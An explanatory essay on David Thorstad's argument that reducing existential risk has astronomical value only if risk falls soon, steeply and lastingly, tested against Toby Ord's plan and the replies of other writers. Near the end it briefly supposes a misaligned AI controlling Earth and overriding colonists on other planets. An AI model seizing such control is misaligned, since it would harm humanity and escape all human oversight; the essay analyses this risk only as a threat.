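# Thorstad's objection to Ord's path to existential security

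## What Ord's three phases require

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from destruction, then think at length about what future it wants, and only then build that future. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that preventing human extinction has the enormous value many philosophers give it only if the danger soon drops to a very low level and stays there. He thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a drop are weak.

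### The terms

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview named after his book, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk as the chance that one will happen. Humanity's potential is the value of the best futures that people could still realistically bring about by acting together. Extinction would destroy that potential because it leaves only one future, with nobody in it. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would also count, and so would a permanent dictatorship, even if billions of people lived under it. The loss must be permanent, so Ord does not think the Black Death came close to qualifying, although it killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans.

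Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading consideration, or the leading one, in what we should do now. In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord describes it loosely as taking humanity's long-term future really seriously. Thorstad uses a stricter version from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. On their version, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near term.

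Longtermists favour reducing existential risk over other causes because later generations cannot undo an existential catastrophe. Thorstad uses "astronomical value thesis" for the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical expected value, meaning value weighted by its probability. The reasoning is that if humanity could flourish for hundreds of millions of years, even a small cut in the chance of losing that future seems worth more than almost anything else one could do. Many who accept the thesis also accept what Thorstad calls existential risk pessimism, the view that existential risk this century is very high. Thorstad sets this risk at 20% in worked examples.

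Ord's own estimate is close to that, at one in six over the next hundred years. The largest risk is artificial intelligence that does not share human aims, with a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe. Engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has yet foreseen add 1 in 30 each, and nuclear war and climate change are put at 1 in 1,000 each. Ord puts all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 per century, based on humanity having survived them for about 2,000 centuries. The man-made risks have no such record, so those numbers are judgements. Ord asks readers to take them as orders of magnitude, a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), four years after the book, Ord thought that climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk up, that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, and that none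 of the estimates had moved far.

At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would survive about six more centuries on average. Ord calls the present period "the precipice" and regards its level of risk as unsustainable, since the period will end either when people reduce the risk or when an existential catastrophe occurs.

### The order of the phases

The first phase is to reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, in which humanity, now secure, works out which of its possible futures would be best. The third is to achieve humanity's potential by bringing that future about.

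In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview, Ord defends this order as plain means-ends reasoning. People whose house is on fire put out the fire, then install alarms and sprinklers, and then decide what to do with the house. He puts security first because only people alive now can deal with this century's risks, while the question of what an ideal world would look like can wait. He doesn't object to starting on that question today, but he doesn't consider it urgent.

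Reflection comes before the final phase for a different reason. Some choices may be irreversible, such as whether to settle other galaxies or replace *Homo sapiens* with something genetically or digitally new. A civilisation that rushed into the wrong choice could destroy its own potential without anyone dying, which would also be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

Ord's three phases are a plan for what humanity would do if it could act as a single coordinated agent. He admits in the same interview that real politics may fall well short of this. Thorstad's objection depends on the separate question of whether to expect humanity to carry out the plan.

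### What counts as security

Existential security has two strands. *Preserving* humanity's potential means escaping current dangers so that civilisation does not fail in the next few decades. *Protecting* it means setting up lasting safeguards so that society is ready to manage or avoid dangers nobody has yet thought of. Ord's examples of protection include treaties and institutions devoted to existential risk, and a public that treats human survival as an obvious priority. Ord told Clearer Thinking that in a secure world, no country could hold nuclear arsenals as large as the American and Russian ones, and people entering synthetic biology might need some vetting.

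Neither strand requires zero risk. In the book, Ord calls zero an impossible target and thinks pursuing it could backfire. Humanity needs to bring the risk per century down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, so that the total risk over the whole future stays small. Ord compares this to a fixed budget of risk that all generations must share.

The book has a worked example. Suppose humanity cut existential risk to 1% per century and held it there. It would then last another 100 centuries on average, which sounds like a lot but is only 5% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has already been around. Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of getting through every century is

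0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 0.9046

so humanity would have a 90.46% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however many centuries went by.

The product settles at that value because the risks add up to a finite sum. A series that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth at each step totals 1% ÷ 0.1, or 10%. The survival chance is slightly better than 90% because a later catastrophe can strike only if humanity has survived until then. If the risk stayed at 1%, the sum would grow without limit, and catastrophe would be certain in the long run.

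Dividing the starting risk by its rate of decline also shows how much depends on where the decline begins. In a talk at a 2019 effective altruism conference, Ord suggested that lowering the risk by "some very small percentage" each century could be enough. That is right if the risk is already tiny. If it starts at one in a million, a decline of 1% per century keeps the total risk at about 0.01%. If it starts at 1%, the same rate of decline leaves humanity only a 37% chance of surviving for ever. If today's risk of one in six fell by a tenth each century, that chance would be about 17%. So gradual improvement from the present level will not deliver security. The risk has to fall steeply before a slow decline can be enough.

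The slow decline in risk is optional if the future is finite and the risk is already very low. Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, or 10 million centuries. A constant risk of one in a billion per century would add up to about 1% over that span. Ord mentioned in the same talk that a risk of one in a million per century would give humanity about a million centuries. If the risk stayed constant at that level, humanity would have roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting as long as Earth is habitable.

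### How much safety the long reflection needs

Ord leaves the length of the reflection open. He guesses that it would be worth reflecting for centuries or more before humanity commits to anything major and irreversible, and for longer still before a project like settling other galaxies. Ordinary life would carry on in the meantime, and Ord offers the Renaissance as a comparison. MacAskill has spoken of a much longer period, about 10,000 years.

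The table gives the chance that humanity completes a period of reflection without an existential catastrophe, at several constant levels of risk. The calculation is an illustration, not Ord's own.

| Risk per century | Average time to catastrophe | Chance of completing 5 centuries | Chance of completing 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 6 centuries | 40% | 1 in 83 million |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 95% | 37% |
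| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 99.5% | 90% |

At today's estimated risk, a reflection on MacAskill's scale has almost no chance of being completed, and even a short one would probably fail. This is the practical case for putting security first. But the table also shows that the reflection is less demanding than the third phase, when humanity is supposed to enjoy its potential over millions of centuries and risk must be very low. If five centuries of reflection are enough, a society could complete them reasonably safely at a risk of 1% per century, which is still far from existential security as Ord defines it.

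The reflection could go badly even if humanity survived it. When 80,000 Hours suggested to Ord that a worldwide conversation about values might look like present-day politics, Ord agreed that current political debate is very poor. Ord's standard is a conclusion that people would still accept in a thousand years, and Ord says market competition and intractable disagreement could hinder reaching it.

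### Soon, deep and lasting

Talk of risk "falling" runs together three properties of the fall: how soon it comes, how far it goes and how long it lasts.

Timing matters because humanity has to survive until the risk falls. At a risk of one in six per century, it has a 69% chance of surviving two centuries, 40% for five, 16% for ten and under 3% for twenty. If a perfect and permanent solution took fifty such centuries to arrive, the chance of surviving to see it would be about 1 in 9,000. Ord accordingly expects the precipice to last no more than a handful of centuries, whether it ends in safety or catastrophe. He expects that work on the necessary norms and institutions could make substantial progress over decades, and his plan doesn't depend on a breakthrough next year. The fall in risk looks sudden only relative to the length of the future it is meant to secure, since it would take three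 centuries out of a possible 10 million.

Risk can easily fall early but not far enough. Ord told Clearer Thinking that halving the risk, from one in six to one in twelve, would raise the average time before catastrophe from six centuries to twelve, but that this "doesn't really fundamentally solve the problem". Today's risk would have to fall about seventeenfold to reach even 1%. Man-made risk would have to fall more than a thousandfold to match the level of natural risk, 1 in 10,000.

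The risk then has to stay low. If a set of treaties cut it to 1 in 10,000 within a century but lapsed three hundred years later, and the old danger returned, humanity would be back on the precipice, having gained only a few centuries. Ord's second strand, the protection of humanity's potential, is meant to prevent this. He hopes that growing wisdom and better institutions will provide that protection.

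Thorstad's version of the required fall is the time of perils hypothesis, a phrase that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will drop to a permanently low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. According to *High risk, low reward*, it can rescue the astronomical value thesis for pessimists only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad's model already assumes that the risk stays at its new level for ever once the dangerous period ends, so permanence is not a separate condition. This assumption is generous to Ord's side.

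The paper is about the value of reducing existential risk and does not discuss the three-phase plan itself, so applying it to the plan takes a small inference. If risk never falls as the hypothesis describes, humanity does not complete the first phase and has little chance of a future long enough to make the third as valuable as Ord hopes.

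## Why high risk lowers the value of survival unless it soon falls

Thorstad argues that people who want to save humanity mainly for the sake of the distant future should not treat a high estimate of existential risk as a reason to do more about it, although large dangers usually deserve more effort than small ones. If every century carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, humanity would last only a few more centuries, on average, after surviving this one.

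Thorstad grants longtermists nearly all of their moral theory. He uses standard expected value reasoning, in which a small chance of an enormous gain can outweigh a certain but modest one. He lets future people count as much as present ones, and his argument is compatible with totalism, the view that a world is better the more total welfare it contains. Many critics of longtermism reject one of these assumptions, and a longtermist can answer them by defending it, but this does not work against Thorstad because his argument does not require rejecting any of them.

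The basic model is Ord's. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he described a simple model on which reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value, and asked what would have to be true for the value to become vast. Appendix E of *The Precipice* contains a short version. Tom Adamczewski, then writing as Thomas Sittler, worked from Ord's unpublished draft to set the model out at greater length in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018). Thorstad credited the model to both men in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper from March 2022. When Thorstad posted a version on the Effective Altruism Forum that August, Adamczewski replied that the model was definitely Ord's and that his own useful contribution had been to explain it. The paper was published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023 as *High risk, low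 reward*, which credits the model to Ord.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad's Simple Model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. It also treats every such catastrophe as an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives it, which has probability 1 − r. It gets the value of the next century with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

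v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, and that later risks stay as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. If humanity survives, it has the value of this century plus the whole future that follows, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The cut is worth the extra chance multiplied by the prize:

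fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so a given proportional cut is worth the same whether risk is high or low. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the cut is worth 0.1v. At a risk of 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. In a draft that Sittler quotes, Ord explains why no level of risk makes the work especially valuable. Either risk is high and not much future lies ahead, or risk is low and nobody can change the chance of getting that future by much, with "no sweet spot between these extremes".

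A tenth of the value of a century of human life is still a great deal. But even eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth no more than v, and realistic projects achieve far less. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth. This would be worth a trillionth of the value of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

This differs greatly from the usual case for reducing existential risk, which multiplies the value of humanity's full potential by a small increase in the chance of reaching it. Sittler, following Ord, calls that calculation the trivial model. It requires the increase in the chance of surviving *all* the risk humanity will ever face, but one can easily use the increase for this century's risk by mistake. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, surviving this century barely raises the chance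 of reaching the full potential.

Measuring the cut in risk in percentage points, rather than as a proportion, weakens the pessimist's case further. One could prefer percentage points because going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. But each point is worth 0.01v/r, so the same reduction is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%.

### Better centuries and longer-lasting cuts

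The assumption that all centuries are equally valuable is too simple, because later ones may have more people, living longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* lets the value of the nth century grow in proportion to n, n² or n³. The cubic case could represent a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed. Thorstad also considers an action that cuts risk by the same fraction in every future century. The table shows what a 10% cut is worth in each case.

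| Assumption | Value of the cut | At 20% risk | At 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | fv/r | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | 75 million v |
| Constant value, cut in every century | fv/[(1 − f)r] | 0.56v | 56v |

Growth helps the optimist far more than the pessimist because it makes the most distant centuries the most valuable, and at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting twenty centuries. Perhaps more surprisingly, the last row shows that permanently lowering the risk from 20% to 18% adds little value, because humanity would still last only a few centuries. Even a permanent 90% cut, to 2% per century, would be worth just 45v.

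Exponential growth, by contrast, could make the expected value of the future infinite despite a risk of 20% per century. The value of a century would have to grow by at least 25% per century, or only about 0.22% a year, for ever. Thorstad objects to the assumption that growth never ends. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries, and in any case someone with a million times more money does not have a million times more welfare. Sittler adds that physics rules out endless exponential growth, since a civilisation expanding through space can grow at best cubically in the long run.

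### A dangerous period that ends

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best option is to drop the assumption of constant risk. In the time of perils model, risk stays at r for N centuries, the perilous period, and then falls to a much lower post-peril risk. V_SAFE is the expected value of the future for a humanity that has reached the end of the perilous period. A cut of fraction f in this century's risk is then worth

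fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ V_SAFE

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the perilous period. It cannot exceed fv, the value of the cut in the Simple Model.

The rest is the benefit from reaching safety. The cut adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity then has a probability of (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ of surviving the other N − 1 perilous centuries and gaining V_SAFE. If risk is constant after the perilous period, the Simple Model gives a V_SAFE of 99v at 1% risk per century and 9,999v at 0.01%.

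Sittler had already worked through such a case, in which risk falls from 10% to 0.1% after ten centuries. Halving this century's risk would then add about 19.5 centuries to humanity's expected lifespan, compared with half a century if risk never fell.

Take Thorstad's standard case, a 10% cut when the perilous risk is 20%. With a perilous period of two centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the cut is worth 160v, which Thorstad accepts could become astronomical once value growth is included. With a post-peril risk of 1% it is worth only 1.6v, although risk has fallen twentyfold. And if the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth about 0.1v at either level, so humanity might as well never become safe. (The preprint's text attaches the 160v to a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16v there, as does the preprint's own table. In the forum version, the time of perils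 figures also appear where the growth figures belong.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces it only for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so that person should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever happens, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy the time they have left.

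The formula also shows when pessimism helps the case for reducing risk. For a given perilous period, the benefit from reaching safety is greatest when r is 1/N. If the period lasts two centuries, this benefit rises with risk until the risk reaches 50% per century. In that case, with a post-peril risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut in the present risk is worth about 20v if that risk is 2% per century and 160v if it is 20%. Thorstad's objection is therefore to high risk that persists, rather than to high risk now. A pessimist is right to treat the danger as a reason for urgency if they expect it to last only a couple of centuries, but not if they expect it to last fifty.

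### Putting Ord's shrinking risk into the formula

Thorstad's model holds post-peril risk constant, whereas Ord wants it to keep falling. This makes a very large difference to V_SAFE. Suppose that risk after the perilous period starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, as in Ord's numerical example, and that humanity can last at most 10 million centuries. Humanity then has about a 90% chance of lasting the whole time, so V_SAFE is about 9 million v. The last row of the table uses this figure, which is an illustrative calculation and does not come from Thorstad or Ord.

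| Risk after the perilous period | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01%, constant | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |
| 1%, shrinking by a tenth each century | 145,000v | 24,000v | 3v |

The top and bottom rows both start from a post-peril risk of 1%. A 10% cut in today's risk is worth 1.6v if the post-peril risk stays at 1%, and 145,000v if it keeps shrinking. Ord's argument therefore needs risk to fall only to about 1% when the dangerous period ends, rather than straight to 0.01%, provided that later generations keep reducing it.

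But the shrinking risk does little to offset a long delay. Every extra century at 20% risk cuts the benefit of reaching safety by a fifth, so the benefit halves roughly every three centuries. After fifty such centuries almost none of it is left, even if safety is worth 9 million v once reached.

The fall doesn't have to be sudden either. If risk shrank by a tenth each century from today's 20%, humanity would have only about a 12% chance of lasting the full 10 million centuries, which is far short of existential security. Yet a 10% cut in this century's risk would still be worth about 30,000v, because a 12% chance of so long a future is worth a lot. If risk shrank by only a hundredth each century, the cut would be worth about 0.1v, about the same as if risk never fell. The value of the cut depends on the total risk humanity must get through before it is safe, so a slow enough decline is as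 bad as a long delay.

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's extension of the model for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, supports the same conclusion. It compares several paths for risk, using years instead of centuries. With the value of each year held constant, a one-year cut in risk was only about 5% more valuable on the decaying path Muñoz Morán chose than under constant risk. The claim that risk will fall therefore has to include how fast it will fall.

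Muñoz Morán also modelled a second dangerous period some time after the first, which lowered the value of a one-year cut in risk by less than a fifth. A single return to high risk would therefore weaken the case for acting now only to a limited extent. Repeated returns would weaken it much more, because ten separate centuries at 20% risk each would leave humanity only an 11% chance of surviving them all.

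### Mark Xu's objections

Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, raised two problems when Thorstad posted the argument on the forum. One was the assumption that risk stays constant after the perilous period. Even at 0.01% per century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting 10 billion years, which Xu found absurd. Xu argued that engineers routinely reduce failure rates enormously when they build aircraft and satellites, that a larger population should be harder to wipe out, and that a richer one should spend more on staying alive. Xu allowed one exception. If any single person could destroy everyone, a larger population would be in more danger, and survival would require very strong coordination.

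Thorstad replied that in most models, humanity has some chance of never going extinct only if risk keeps falling exponentially or faster, and does so quickly. He accepted that this could happen but wanted to know what would cause it. A slower fall can be enough, since risks that shrink in proportion to 1/n² also add up to a finite total. His request for a cause is still fair, because Xu's general points about wealth and engineering make some decline plausible but don't show that it will be fast or start soon. Xu has the stronger argument about the model itself, because holding risk constant at 1% instead of letting it shrink by a tenth each century reduces the value of cutting risk today by a factor of about 90,000.

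Xu's other complaint was about growth. Xu thought that later centuries might be worth more than a billion times as much as this one, judging by the energy a civilisation could draw from the sun. Xu proposed a logistic curve, in which value grows very fast and then levels off at a physical limit. This avoids Thorstad's objection to endless exponential growth. Thorstad agreed that he had not modelled such a curve and said it would be interesting to see. He added that even vast future value counts for little if humanity is unlikely enough to reach it.

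The strength of that reply depends on when the growth comes. Suppose that risk stays at 20% per century for ever, but each century becomes worth a billion v once ten centuries have passed. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 11 million v. If the growth takes fifty centuries to arrive, the cut is worth about 1,400v, and if it takes a hundred, the cut is back to about 0.1v. Muñoz Morán found a similarly large effect. With risk at roughly 20% per century, switching from constant to logistic value made a one-year cut in risk about 360,000 times more valuable, while adding a time of perils to the logistic case multiplied that value by only about another 48. Those figures depend on the growth rate and ceiling chosen for the runs, but they show that the astronomical value thesis can hold under permanently high risk if value grows enormously and soon. Thorstad's conclusion needs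 that qualification, and he comes close to conceding it when he says, in discussing cubic growth, that expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference.

Early growth would not rescue Ord's plan, however. If risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would still probably be gone within a few centuries, no matter how good those centuries were. Ord would also delay settling other galaxies until after the long reflection, so the largest gains in value would come late. If risk stayed high during the wait, most of the expected value of those gains would be lost.

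## Reasons to expect risk to fall, and their weaknesses

Pessimists think existential risk is high because people have invented technologies powerful enough to destroy humanity. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be far more powerful. By the same reasoning, later centuries should be more dangerous than this one, so anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain what will bring it down. Thorstad considers three possible causes: growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space. He sets AI aside as too large a subject for the paper.

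### Wisdom

Like Sagan, Ord blames the danger more on a lack of wisdom than on an excess of technology. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power but still immature, and hopes it will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion and unity. These would belong to humanity as a whole. A group can have traits that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

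Thorstad calls the appeal to wisdom "thin on details". He finds that Ord says little about why these virtues should grow dramatically, or how their growth would reduce risk quickly and substantially. Ord may not have meant to make a forecast. Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, quotes a passage in which Ord says that one could treat the virtues simply as a way to diagnose humanity's weaknesses and suggest remedies. Such a diagnosis could be correct even if humanity never acted on it.

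Thorstad examines what more virtue might achieve by looking at unity and patience. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm a global catastrophe would do, whereas a united humanity would count all of it. But a country with 5% of the world's population already counts 5% of the harm, so unification could make prevention at most twenty times as important to it, which Thorstad considers orders of magnitude too little.

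That figure limits how much more governments would care, but not how far risk would fall. Twenty times the concern might achieve little if governments had already taken the easy precautions, or a great deal if they had neglected them. Even if risk fell in exact proportion, it would drop from 20% per century to 1%, low enough for a slow further decline to bring security. Unity could then explain the steep initial fall, but something else would have to keep risk falling afterwards.

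Governments have little incentive to be patient, because short election cycles push politicians towards quick results and people who are not yet born have no vote. Some governments have appointed commissioners for future generations or set up citizens' assemblies. Thorstad accepts that such reforms can help, but he doubts they could lead a mostly impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. Voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

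Sandberg offers a partial answer. He argues that institutions can give a civilization a virtue that few of its members have. Science, for example, makes progress although individual scientists are biased, because its procedures remove their mistakes. Other institutions could stop people from using up a resource too early, or start projects that bring benefits only in the remote future. But Sandberg doubts that humanity can yet act as a single agent, because no higher authority governs its states. He sees agreements such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as signs that it may learn to do so. He also thinks humanity needs virtue before the long reflection, to get through the dangers that come first. If so, Ord's plan cannot rely on the reflection to make humanity wise.

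A civilization can lose a virtue it has acquired. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Against Longtermism* (2022), argues that competition will prevent humanity from becoming permanently cautious, because groups that leave the sacrifices caution requires to others will gain an advantage over groups that make them. A selfish group might profit from a technology with a 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, and flourish for a long time before the disaster happened. Suppressing such groups could require force, which brings the risks of war. Schwitzgebel expects many future generations to face a risk of perhaps 1% per century or more.

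A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is about 9.5% per century, while 1 in 1,000,000 per year is 0.01% per century, the same as Ord's estimate for natural risk. At 0.01% per century, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another million years, but at 1% it would have almost none. Selection pressure is a good reason to doubt that risk will fall to zero, but it gives no reason to expect one of these levels over another. Schwitzgebel conceded in the comments that a 1% chance of permanently low risk may be reasonable, and that the argument might therefore not be enough on its own.

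### Ord's reasons for a continuing decline

Ord gives two reasons why keeping risk on a downward path may be easier than it seems. First, some actions reduce risk in many centuries at once. A better understanding of the dangers, or an institution for managing them, can protect later generations as well as the present one, so constant effort could make risk fall over time.

Suppose people add one safeguard each century, and each safeguard cuts risk by a tenth. If the safeguards last forever, risk falls by a tenth each century, as in Ord's numerical example. If each one lasts ten centuries, at most ten will be working at any time, and risk will settle at about 35% of its original level. People could make up for the losses by adding safeguards faster, but they would have to work harder and harder, which Ord hoped to avoid. So the argument depends on safeguards that last, and Thorstad doubts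 that institutions founded today will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now.

Ord's other reason is that the supply of dangerous new technologies may run out. This answers Thorstad's challenge more directly, since humanity would stop inventing new ways to destroy itself once it reached a technological ceiling. How much this would help depends on where the risk comes from. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish "transition risk", which comes from developing a technology, from "state risk", which comes from having it. Only transition risk would end at the ceiling. The ability to engineer pathogens, for example, would still be dangerous. Humanity would also have to reach the ceiling within a few centuries for the perilous period to be short.

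### World governance

Political unity might make governments care about everyone, and Karim Jebari and Julia Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that it would also remove some of the causes of risk. They have in mind global institutions that states regard as legitimate, and that would settle disputes, make war between states much less likely and help countries cooperate. The arrangement could be anything from a close union of sovereign states to a single world state.

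A system of this kind would reduce the risk of war between great powers, which Jebari and Adler think is the only likely cause of a nuclear exchange large enough to threaten extinction. It would also reduce arms races, which encourage states to develop dangerous technology carelessly. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 its bioweapons programme accidentally released anthrax. Global institutions could also deal with free riding, for example by penalising countries that leave others to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

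Jebari and Adler reject Thorstad's twentyfold limit. Two governments that care deeply about human survival may still race to build a dangerous weapon, because each fears what the other will do if it stops. Making both care twenty times as much might not end the race, but an authority both trusted could. This is a good reply to Thorstad's argument about unity, because his calculation leaves out such changes in how states behave towards one another.

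It is less clear that this system will come about. Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of international relations. Some realists, who think states put their own security first, argue that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to remain without a common authority. Liberals expect trade, democracy and international institutions to bind countries ever more closely. The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee that recognition. He guesses that one will exist within about 200 years.

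For the other theories, Jebari and Adler infer the timing from recent trends, such as the growth of world trade from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. Growing trade is weak evidence that states will give up control of their armies. The realist John Mearsheimer thinks they never will, because institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and cannot overcome those states' rivalry. Jebari and Adler note that liberals dispute this, but they do not pursue the question themselves.

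They admit that the size of the reduction is "difficult to predict". Part of the reduction follows from their definition, since a system that failed to make war much less likely would not meet it. The definition doesn't settle how much risk would remain from a laboratory accident or from a small group that wanted to cause a pandemic. They conclude that the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, would probably be survivable, but that their argument may not support a billion-year future. That might be enough for the long reflection in Ord's plan, but the third phase would lack the security it needs.

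The evidence that a fall in risk would last is also mixed. Jebari and Adler take no position on which form of governance will emerge, and cite different theorists for the stability of each. But Wendt holds that anything short of a world state eventually breaks down, which would include the looser unions that liberals expect. Another of their sources, Daniel Deudney, thinks joint control of the most destructive weapons would be stable at least while Earth is the only geopolitical actor, which might change if humanity spread to other planets.

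The argument is also harder to apply to Ord, because Jebari and Adler discuss only extinction, while Ord counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe too. A world state could make extinction less likely and permanent dictatorship more likely. Sandberg likewise warns that a world order capable of controlling risk could still be "profoundly unvirtuous".

### Wealth

A richer society can spend more on safety and may be more willing to. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity might be in a time of perils because it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis.

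Aschenbrenner's model divides the economy into two sectors, one producing consumer goods and the other producing safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety output. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they would lose more in a catastrophe, so it makes sense to move workers and researchers into safety. Risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Economists call a path of this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution. But Aschenbrenner accepted that catastrophe may be unavoidable if economic growth raises risk strongly and the returns to research diminish quickly.

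Thorstad makes three objections:

- The largest risks come from technology, such as advanced AI and synthetic biology, and not from consumption. In the model, technology is also used to produce safety, so results about consumption may not carry over to it.
- Safety research can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks that developing one would be a bad idea.
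- The model assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way. In reality each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others, and politicians tend to neglect the distant future.

The successor paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner changes the model to make technology the source of risk. It sets the risk at any moment to

δ = k Aᵅ xᵝ

Here A is the level of technology, which also determines how much people could consume. People consume a share x of that amount and give up the rest for safety, by banning risky production methods or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The constant k sets the overall level of risk, and α and β measure how strongly risk responds to technology and to x.

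If x stays the same, better technology always increases risk, as Thorstad says. But risk can still fall if society gives up a growing share of its possible consumption. This answers the first objection, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They also show that the curve can still occur when the danger comes from developing new technologies.

In the model, humanity can survive in the long run only if two conditions hold. First, β must exceed α, so that people could reduce risk by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. The parameter γ measures how quickly it falls, and must be greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

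In their simulation, risk is now about 0.1% per year, or roughly 10% per century, and starts to fall in about 25 years. The simulation gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today. Under their formula for the long run, risk falls by about 0.4% per year, or a third per century, much faster than in Ord's example.

This illustration shows how wealth could make risk fall soon, steeply and permanently, but not that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α = 1 and β = 2 partly to make the illustration clear. If α were 1.9, the same formula would give a decline of only about 4% per century. If risk started at 10% per century, humanity's chance of surviving forever would be 73% if the risk fell by a third each century, but about 7% if it fell by 4%. Nobody has measured how α compares with β for technologies that do not yet exist.

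The new model only partly addresses the objection that safety research can itself be dangerous. In the model, society can reduce risk by not using a technology, so it doesn't always need to invent another one to protect itself. But every sacrifice of consumption in the model makes people safer, which Thorstad's asteroid example calls into question.

Thorstad's objection about how society divides its resources still stands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume optimal policy, and they cite work arguing that actual policy falls far short of it. However, the planner in their model can discount the future at an ordinary economic rate and still choose enough safety to give humanity a chance of lasting forever, so people needn't become as patient as Thorstad thinks Ord requires. They do still need to act together, and a world of competing states has no single planner. The argument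 from wealth is therefore much stronger if something like Jebari and Adler's world governance comes first.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) keep the Kuznets curve and put more weight on the possibility that faster development brings technological solutions sooner. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive. That conclusion is about how fast technology should advance, and the curve still relies on a planner who is willing to pay for safety.

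### Space settlement

A catastrophe on one planet could not end humanity if people lived independently on several. Settling other planets would work best against natural disasters, since an asteroid that hits Earth will not also hit Mars. But Ord estimates natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century, so eliminating all of it would lower total risk from 16.67% to about 16.66%.

Settlement would do much less to reduce the risks from engineered pandemics and AI, which make up most of Ord's estimate. Thorstad argues that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to other planets in the solar system, and that a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop an AI that controlled Earth. Ord agrees that space settlement is not enough. He says in the book that the risks of disease, war and tyranny are correlated across planets, and that misaligned AI would probably affect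 them all.

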